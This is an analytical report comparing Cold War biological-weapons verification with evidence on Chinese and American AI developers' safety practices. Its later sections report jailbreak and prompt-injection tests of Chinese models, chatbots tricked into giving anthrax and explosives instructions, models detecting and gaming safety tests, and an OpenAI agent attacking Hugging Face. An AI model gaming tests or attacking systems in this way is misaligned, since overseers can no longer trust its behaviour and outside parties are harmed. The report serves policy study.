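After the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union gave a nearly correct death toll but a false explanation. American analysts identified the cause correctly, and their early estimate of the deaths was much more accurate than some of the figures they received later. However, one of their reasons for suspecting that cause was wrong. In about 1980 the CIA argued that the Soviet Union had dealt with the outbreak almost entirely with troops, but Meselson and his colleagues found that soldiers had done little or nothing in the medical response. Civilian teams had vaccinated about 47,000 people.

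The amount that escaped mattered because a tiny release could have come from vaccine research, which the convention allows. Meselson and his colleagues estimated the amount from deaths in a factory building 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2% of the workers died. If people vary greatly in how easily they catch the disease, a dose of nine spores each would have been enough to kill that many, and the laboratory would have needed to release only a few milligrams. If everyone is equally vulnerable, the release would have to have been about 150 times as large, or nearly a gram. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kilograms. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure.

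The field study could show where the spores came from, but information about what the laboratory was doing with them came from insiders. Kanatjan Alibekov, known as Ken Alibek, was second in command of Biopreparat before he defected to the United States in 1992. He told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, and that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city. He also said that Compound 19 had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale. Alibek had heard about the filter from others, but his account fits the map.

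After the accident, the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Outsiders could not have told where the Soviets were now working, let alone whether they had become more careful.

### Defectors, admissions and visits

Before 1989 the American government accused the Soviet Union of running a large biological weapons programme and of using new biotechnology in it. Wampler and Blanton conclude that these accusations, which many scientists thought exaggerated, understated the problem.

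The first detailed correction came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. (Leitenberg dates the defection to late October and Zilinskas to March.) The two Western governments protested to Moscow together in March 1990. Over the next sixteen months, their leaders and diplomats raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times. Gorbachev denied that it existed, but Politburo papers show that he knew about it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes records in which Soviet leaders debated how to keep it covered up.

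Pasechnik was a better witness than the defector who misled the West about Iraq, because he had run part of the Soviet biological weapons programme and his hosts could question him directly. Alibek later confirmed much of his account. But Biopreparat excluded even its managers from high-level decisions, so neither man could explain at first hand why the Politburo had approved the programme or how the army planned to use the weapons.

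In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, privately admitted to President Bush that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and that a military accident had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The admission is strong evidence, since it embarrassed his country and he had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. His assurance that the work had stopped was less reliable. He banned the programme that spring, but by September the American and British governments believed it was continuing. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials went back to saying that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research.

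Both sides learned more from visits when the visitors had worked on weapons and could choose what to look at. Petrovsky's tour in 1972 seems to have changed nothing in Moscow. In December 1991 Alibek, who had believed that the American programme still existed, toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. He later wrote that he could see the sites had not made weapons for many years. In 1995 American specialists went to Stepnogorsk, by then in independent Kazakhstan, and learned that the plant could have made an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days.

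Western governments also paid to convert many Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, which let Western staff see what the sites were doing. Leitenberg considers this access good assurance that the work there became legitimate. Russia had promised in September 1992 to open its military laboratories too, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. When Zilinskas wrote twenty years later, the three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and he could not say whether their weapons work had stopped.

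## How do assumptions about China enter American AI decisions, and what does China assume in return?

During the Cold War, intelligence agencies were responsible for judging how safely a rival worked. In AI, many of the most prominent claims about a rival's recklessness come from companies that are also deciding how much to invest in safety and lobbying the governments that might regulate them. Chinese officials and researchers have their own theories about why Americans make these claims.

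### What companies promise if a competitor is careless

The leading American developers publish voluntary safety policies that list dangerous abilities a model might gain and the safeguards the company would then apply. In writing these policies, each company has to decide what it will do if a competitor releases a similar model without safeguards.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to bring the risks of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from more ambitious measures, which it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledges that this has not happened yet,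 so it loosened its promise because of a forecast.

Some of Anthropic's remaining promises depend on evidence about competitors. They apply to highly capable models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it promises to delay if necessary to match their safeguards. Otherwise it promises no delay, though it would "strongly consider" one.

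Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI could lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, but only after rigorously confirming, rather than assuming, that this had happened. It also had to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote more loosely in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so OpenAI or Google DeepMind may have changed its wording since.

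| Company and version | Effect of competitors' conduct | If the evidence about competitors is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, or if careful competitors have better safeguards | No promise to delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without them | Safeguards stay |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May not adopt measures that others do not adopt | No rule |

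Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that a Chinese developer is protecting a dangerous model properly. Under OpenAI's rule, the company would keep its safeguards, because the rival's carelessness has not been confirmed. Anthropic's promise to delay would not apply, because it requires strong evidence that the rival is careful. Doubt about a rival therefore has the same effect on that promise as proof that it is careless. Anthropic also keeps a set of basic safeguards whatever others do, so this comparison is slightly unfair to it.

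These clauses are weak evidence of China's influence in particular, because a careless American competitor would trigger them just as easily. They may still spread. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still favors honesty about constraints over promises that a company would not keep.

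### From sales pitch to national policy

AI companies have used competition with China as a political argument for almost a decade. Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

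This is one official's opinion and does not show what Altman believed. China did have a public plan to lead the AI industry by 2030, but that is very different from running a crash programme to build AGI.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by the risks of their use.

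American officials have sometimes used competition with China to justify an AI decision after it was made. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". But R1 is very unlikely to have been the reason for the repeal, which the 2024 Republican platform had already promised.

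Dario Amodei concluded instead that DeepSeek's releases made controls on chip exports "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, quotes this view in an interview with him.

The Trump administration wrote in the first line of its July 2025 AI Action Plan that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan proposes removing regulations, discouraging state AI laws, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the plan and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

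The Transformer article accepts that some people who tell the race story believe it and have legitimate concerns. The publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links to Anthropic and has supported research groups that influenced Biden's chip controls. The article criticises those groups and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as the opponents of regulation, which makes it more credible.

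### Slowing down, but no further than the lead allows

On 12 September 2026, the technology executive Amodei proposed an AI slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but used the China argument to limit it. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

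According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of the American lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppose that lead is four months and China keeps the same pace. If American companies slow to three-quarters of their normal speed, they lose three months of the lead each year, so they can continue for 16 months. At half speed, they can continue for eight. If the lead is really eight months, both periods double. Under this rule, an error in estimating Chinese capability therefore changes how much time American companies have for safety.

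The rule does not depend on how careful Chinese developers are, but Amodei also wrote that the party's projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning the risks of building systems that pursue the wrong goals. In the same essay, he acknowledged that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Bauschard calls Amodei's case more asserted than demonstrated. Amodei may be right that Chinese developers are less careful, but he needed evidence about them to show it.

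Washington mostly rejected even a limited slowdown. In posts on his social network that week, Trump treated the issue as a question of who wins. Leavy (2026) endorsed this view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi reports both remarks). The second claim does not follow from the first, because a country could refuse to pause development and still require safety tests.

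On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An administration with that preference would probably have avoided binding rules even without a Chinese rival. Trump also turned down calls to cooperate with China on safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

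In November Amodei repeated that a full stop was neither feasible nor desirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic nevertheless slowed some of its work. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It continued smaller-scale research.

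Dario Amodei proposed a law with five elements, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his reply to the objection that China would benefit. He argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter chip controls, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is still badly inadequate and that its effort to lead the field makes others race too.

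The delay could also show how rivals respond when a leading company holds back, though six weeks is probably too short for a clear answer.

### The case that the danger is real

A Chinese lead could be dangerous even if Chinese developers were extremely careful. Amodei argues that if they avoided alignment risks, their government could still dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

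The American lead is small by some measures. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In a paper on what AI competition might look like in 2028, however, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. No authority could force China to keep a promise to slow down, and a lost lead might be impossible to regain. Together, these concerns would justify guarding against even an unlikely Chinese breakthrough.

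The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that a lead in AI would bring military dominance so quickly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points out that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than eye-catching weapons. He concedes that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. He and Amodei disagree mainly about this possibility, and historical examples cannot settle it.

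Bauschard accepts that the United States needs competitive AI for its defence but sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears that AI will escape human control, yet seems to expect it to obey Beijing. The objection is only partly fair, because Amodei treats a Chinese loss of control and Chinese domination as alternative dangers. Bauschard's more troubling warning comes from a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine. It suggested that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent.

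Taking the Chinese threat seriously can also be a reason to slow down. Parrack argues that a slower pace would give American laboratories time to protect their models from Chinese spies. The United States could slow down and still run more AI than China. If it has nine units of computing power to China's one, and China uses half its unit for research, the United States can use the same amount and have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5. It could then run 17 times as much AI as China in its economy and armed forces.

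### How American motives look from China

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. But the essay did ask Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, so a Chinese reader could reasonably see it as an attempt to hold China back.

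Chinese commentators also suspected a commercial motive. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation in the state-run Global Times, points out that the essay appeared a day after reports that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. The company had also signed deals for computing power worth more than $180 billion. One analyst thought the leaders wanted to turn a temporary advantage into rules that would burden smaller competitors.

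Some Americans share this suspicion. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. David Sacks accused the companies of "regulatory capture", or obtaining rules that serve their own interests. Chinese state media quoted him approvingly, although he had used the race with China to justify deregulation.

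Outsiders can check some of the Chinese theory's predictions. In September Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that "No company will actually slow down". Anthropic's later delay is weak evidence against this, since a company could accept six weeks' delay for the sake of its reputation. A delay of a year, or one that lost the company its lead, would be much harder to explain as public relations.

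*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a widely shared blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that if he stopped working, other companies would develop their models anyway, and that "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post is better evidence of what Chinese AI researchers think than state media, which have to follow the government's line.

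His reasoning is the American "but China" argument with the sides reversed. Most comments that Zhang found on Chinese technology forums supported him. These comments show hostility to Anthropic among people who work in Chinese AI, but the most active commenters on a viral post are not representative, and censorship affects what people publish.

Zhang thinks Chinese observers look for Americans' hidden motives in company finances and opinion polls, and overlook how sincerely some Americans believe what they say. When she told a Chinese man at a conference that Amodei supports chip controls because he wants democracies to lead in a powerful technology, he found this too simple to be the whole story.

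Americans who see a race to AGI may also be misreading China. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power into one project. Pooling that much computing power would be hard to hide, even in a secret programme.

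American talk of a race may also weaken people in China who want stricter safety rules. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when Washington published the Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single anonymous remark, and nobody has shown that China dropped a rule because of the plan. But the effect is plausible, because the Global Times now presents American safety proposals as a weapon against Chinese companies, and a Chinese official who proposed something similar could face the same charge.

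### Reason or excuse?

A belief about China changed a decision if the same people would have decided differently without it. The belief probably mattered most in the chip controls that the Biden administration introduced in October 2022. They make little sense without a Chinese rival, and governments have kept forms of them despite opposition from Nvidia, which loses sales because of them. Amodei's limit on slowing is another likely case, because he says how far he would slow down and makes that depend on the size of the lead over China.

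Elsewhere the belief looks more like an excuse. Technology companies would have had reasons to oppose privacy rules, safety tests and copyright limits even if China had no AI industry. Zuckerberg cited competition with China to defend facial recognition, and OpenAI cited it in support of most of its policy requests. People also use the belief to justify opposite policies. Nvidia and David Sacks argue that America wins by selling chips to China, while Amodei argues that it wins by withholding them, so the belief alone can't explain why they disagree.

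A lobbyist who would oppose a safety law anyway may use China as an excuse, but the argument may still change a legislator's vote. Samm Sacks described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The assumption's influence therefore depends heavily on whether the listener can check it. The intelligence official who doubted Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project worked in one of the few parts of government that could.

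## What is known about the safety practice of Chinese AI developers?

Anyone can use public information to check part of the claim that Chinese AI developers are careless. The Chinese government publishes its AI rules, and Chinese companies release many of their best systems as *open-weight models*, which anyone can download, run and test.

Some of this evidence is easy to fake. A careless company can sign a pledge as easily as a careful one, but it is less likely to hold back a finished product, because the delay costs money. A *costly signal* is an action that a reckless actor would probably avoid because it is expensive or hard to fake.

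### Pledges and warnings

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments organised by a government-backed industry alliance. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers and to be more open about them, but nobody enforces these promises.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu joined American and European developers in promising to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Two years later, Zhipu still had not published one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The French company Mistral made the same promise, and the institute was still urging it to publish a full framework.

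Chinese leaders talk about the largest dangers of AI more often than many Americans assume. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, collects their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

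The Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and Yi Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction. Both help lead China's AI safety institute. Their warnings are probably sincere, since they have repeated them for years, but neither man decides when a company releases a model. Other advisers, such as Gao Wen, put development first.

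The government's technical advice has moved closer to the scientists' views. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a safety framework every year since 2024. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its speed and direction might escape human control. The framework has an annex on managing the risks of agents, but its first priority is promoting AI innovation, and companies do not have to follow it.

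### What the law requires

Chinese AI companies must obey many binding rules, most of them about what a model says. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe the main ones. Since 2023, any generative AI service open to the Chinese public has had to reflect "core socialist values" and appear in a public registry before launch. Under the technical standard TC260-003, developers must sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. Developers must also suspend users who keep trying to provoke forbidden answers.

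This kind of test catches common material, such as political criticism on a web forum, but would almost never catch rare, dangerous material. A collection of ten million documents that included 500 detailed recipes for a nerve agent would pass easily, because the recipes make up only 0.005% of it.

The rules now cover more than politics. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls them the most extensive in the world. Regulators first used registration and testing to protect the state's control of information, then used the same system to require labels on AI-generated content and restrict companion chatbots. They are now working on safeguards for agents. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that in July 2026 the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, which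 will cover problems such as data leaks and false answers.

Chinese courts also put some pressure on AI developers. Under a new opinion of the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault, and the court expects more care from providers whose systems act more autonomously (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

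These rules show that the state can make companies test a model before launch, and that companies comply. They do much less to prevent a catastrophe, because the 2023 measures exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. A model could therefore help its makers design a successor, or try to escape their control, before the measures applied to it.

### What the companies publish

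Chinese developers publish safety test results for few of their models. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

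The companies may have tested more models privately. The total also includes models from 2021, when hardly anyone published such tests, and the 857 releases from nine companies must include many minor versions. A count limited to each company's strongest recent models would be a better measure of danger.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, concentrates on leading developers. For its summer 2026 index, it gathered public evidence up to 3 June and gave it to seven experts, who graded each company from A to F.

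| Company | Country | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | United States | F | D- | F | D |
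| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta and xAI on current harms, a category based partly on how models behave in standard safety tests. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own initiative.

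The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell a secretive company from a careless one, because it relies mainly on what companies disclose. It tried to correct for this by briefing the graders on Chinese law and sending every company a questionnaire. Z.ai answered the questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The index does not cover ByteDance, Tencent or Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

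DeepSeek's grade is already out of date in one respect. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of a new policy on severe risks, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes how it works. DeepSeek assesses each unreleased model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then places the model in one of three tiers:

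- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in the relevant area. DeepSeek may release the weights after a safety assessment.
- **L2:** the model equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. DeepSeek must also analyse its risk limits, apply safeguards and get approval from a new ethics committee of at least seven people.
- **L3:** the model equals or beats the best models of any kind. DeepSeek may release the weights only if an assessment shows a sufficient margin of safety, and the committee must approve.

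The main weakness of open-weight models is that the input and output filters a company can apply on its own servers do not come with the downloaded weights. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, DeepSeek will therefore turn these filters off when it tests any model it plans to release openly.

The tiers depend on what competitors have done, much like the American clauses about careless rivals. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is better at breaking into computers than any open-weight model, which puts it in L2. If Alibaba releases a stronger one the next week, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is just as dangerous. There is a case for this, because a second dangerous model adds less harm than the first. But if every developer used the same rule, each release would loosen the limits on the next.

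Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises once safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek's policy was only two days old on 5 December, so the company had no record of compliance to judge.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but briefly held back the weights while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained the model in cybersecurity. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 found software flaws about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 (84.5% against 83.8% on one test) but was worse at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0% on another).

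Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese company had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay an open release before. Z.ai released the weights after the delay, according to NIST, the American government's standards institute.

Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights is weak evidence of caution, because even a reckless developer could easily wait that long. The announcement also advertised the model, since warning that a hacking tool is too capable to release makes it sound impressive. Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users, which is hard to do once anyone can download and alter the model. Keeping the weights private permanently would have been much stronger evidence of caution.

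A *safety norm* is a safety practice that developers in a country expect of one another, with some consequence for breaking it. Z.ai's delay and DeepSeek's policy came less than four months apart and could be the beginning of one. That depends on whether the next Chinese company to release a powerful model without testing it faces consequences.

### What outside testers found

Outsiders can test how an open-weight model behaves without relying on its maker's claims. The most detailed tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025 it tried a common *jailbreak*, a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards, on models from DeepSeek and American companies. NIST reported that the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

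Ten months later a different Chinese model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai released in June. The testers sent it 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the most effective jailbreak. The testers also hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether an attacker could take control of the model while it worked for someone else. None of the 31 publicly known attacks they tried succeeded.

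GLM-5.2 did badly when the malicious purpose of a request was less obvious. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Its developer, Z.ai, had published no results of its own on the model's cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

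The comparison is slightly unfair to Z.ai. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may apply to its online service, while the American models in the safeguard tests kept their makers' filters. The results may exaggerate the danger from people who use Z.ai's website, but they understate the danger from people who download the weights, because downloaders can remove the safeguards.

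The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model was much less capable than the best American models, though. In a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so it was an easier target than a well-run company's network.

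The American testers have an interest in the result. NIST lists "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among the aims of the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), along with evaluating adversaries' systems. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, responded to the 2025 test of DeepSeek by saying that "American AI dominates".

There are still reasons to trust the measurements. CAISI published findings favorable to Z.ai, described its methods, and judged that GLM-5.2 had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same conclusion, based on British testers' own narrow cyber tasks. This agreement supports the figures on ability more than those on safeguards. CAISI's interest is more likely to affect what it tests and what politicians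 say afterwards than the measurements themselves.

A newer problem for all developers' safety tests is that models can detect them. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models rarely detected tests until early 2026, but within a few months did so almost as often as American ones. In one case, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave differently in use.

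### Hopeful and sceptical readings

People who study Chinese AI safety often disagree because they look at different evidence. MIRI bases its case on statements by Chinese leaders and scientists. These statements show that Chinese officials know about the danger of losing control of AI, which contradicts the claim that nobody in China takes it seriously, but they are not evidence that any developer changed its conduct. MIRI also has a reason to emphasise Chinese willingness to cooperate, because it wants an international agreement.

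Wagner bases his optimism on conduct, but only on a few recent cases, and his consultancy works to promote AI safety in China. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, relies on Chinese regulations and the officials who write them. He is hopeful about the officials' skill rather than their motives. He would not accept a Chinese official's word that the government takes a risk seriously, but he thinks detailed technical talks soon reveal whether the other side has thought about it. Without such contact, he expects leaders in both countries to assume the worst.

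China Media Project bases its scepticism partly on its own experiments. Using a jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, its researchers got DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots to give instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one of the same prompts. The test was informal and covered two models, and CAISI's later results for GLM-5.2 suggest that at least one Chinese company has improved. But the test showed that close government supervision had not fixed a well-known fault.

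China Media Project also points to an official commentary saying that the 2025 safety framework will help win international trust so that Chinese AI can expand abroad. This is good evidence of a commercial motive but weaker evidence of insincerity, since an airline that advertises its safety record may also maintain its planes properly. A more serious reason for doubt is that China has made open-source AI a national strategy, which Xi has promised to deepen. If officials had to choose between that strategy and withholding a dangerous model, they might choose the strategy, and DeepSeek's L3 rule will eventually test this.

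Wong and Fedasiuk argue in War on the Rocks that Chinese regulators have so far seen model safety mainly as a matter of protecting the regime, and the binding rules largely support this claim. But Wong and Fedasiuk are most concerned that Chinese standards will spread abroad and shut American companies out of foreign markets, which could happen even if Chinese developers were very careful.

Another alarmed report, the Center for New American Security's *Red Lines* (2026), counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. One careless company among them could cause harm even if the others followed DeepSeek's policy.

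These readings are mostly compatible. Chinese officials can worry about losing control of AI and worry more about losing power, but Chinese companies do too little safety testing for either worry to reassure foreigners much.

### American conduct by the same yardstick

Among American developers, Anthropic has loosened its safety promises, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

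| Kind of evidence | Chinese developers | American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges | 17 companies signed in 2024, but Z.ai had published no framework by June 2026 | The leading companies published frameworks, then four weakened their pledges to pause |
| Binding rules | Registration and testing before public launch, mainly of content | State laws in California, New York and Illinois, some not yet in force |
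| Published risk assessment | Three companies graded, all F | Grades from C+ to D- |
| Outside tests of safeguards | GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but helped build attacks and answered more biology questions | Tested models answered fewer biology questions |
| Holding back a model | Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks | Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted organisations |

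The American government has also intervened directly. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The order relied on export controls, not safety rules, but it still took a powerful model off the market.

On this evidence, the leading American companies are more careful than the Chinese ones, or at least disclose more of their work. The five American companies in the index average 1.78 on its 4.3-point scale, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is 2.01 points, almost twice the gap between the national averages. Knowing which company a developer is would therefore help more in judging how careful it is than knowing only its country.

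A developer that publishes safety tests can still have accidents. The most serious known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI, which has one of the better grades for risk assessment. When one of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Baptista and Chen. Chinese companies may have had similar incidents without reporting them.

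### Is Beijing racing, and how far behind is it?

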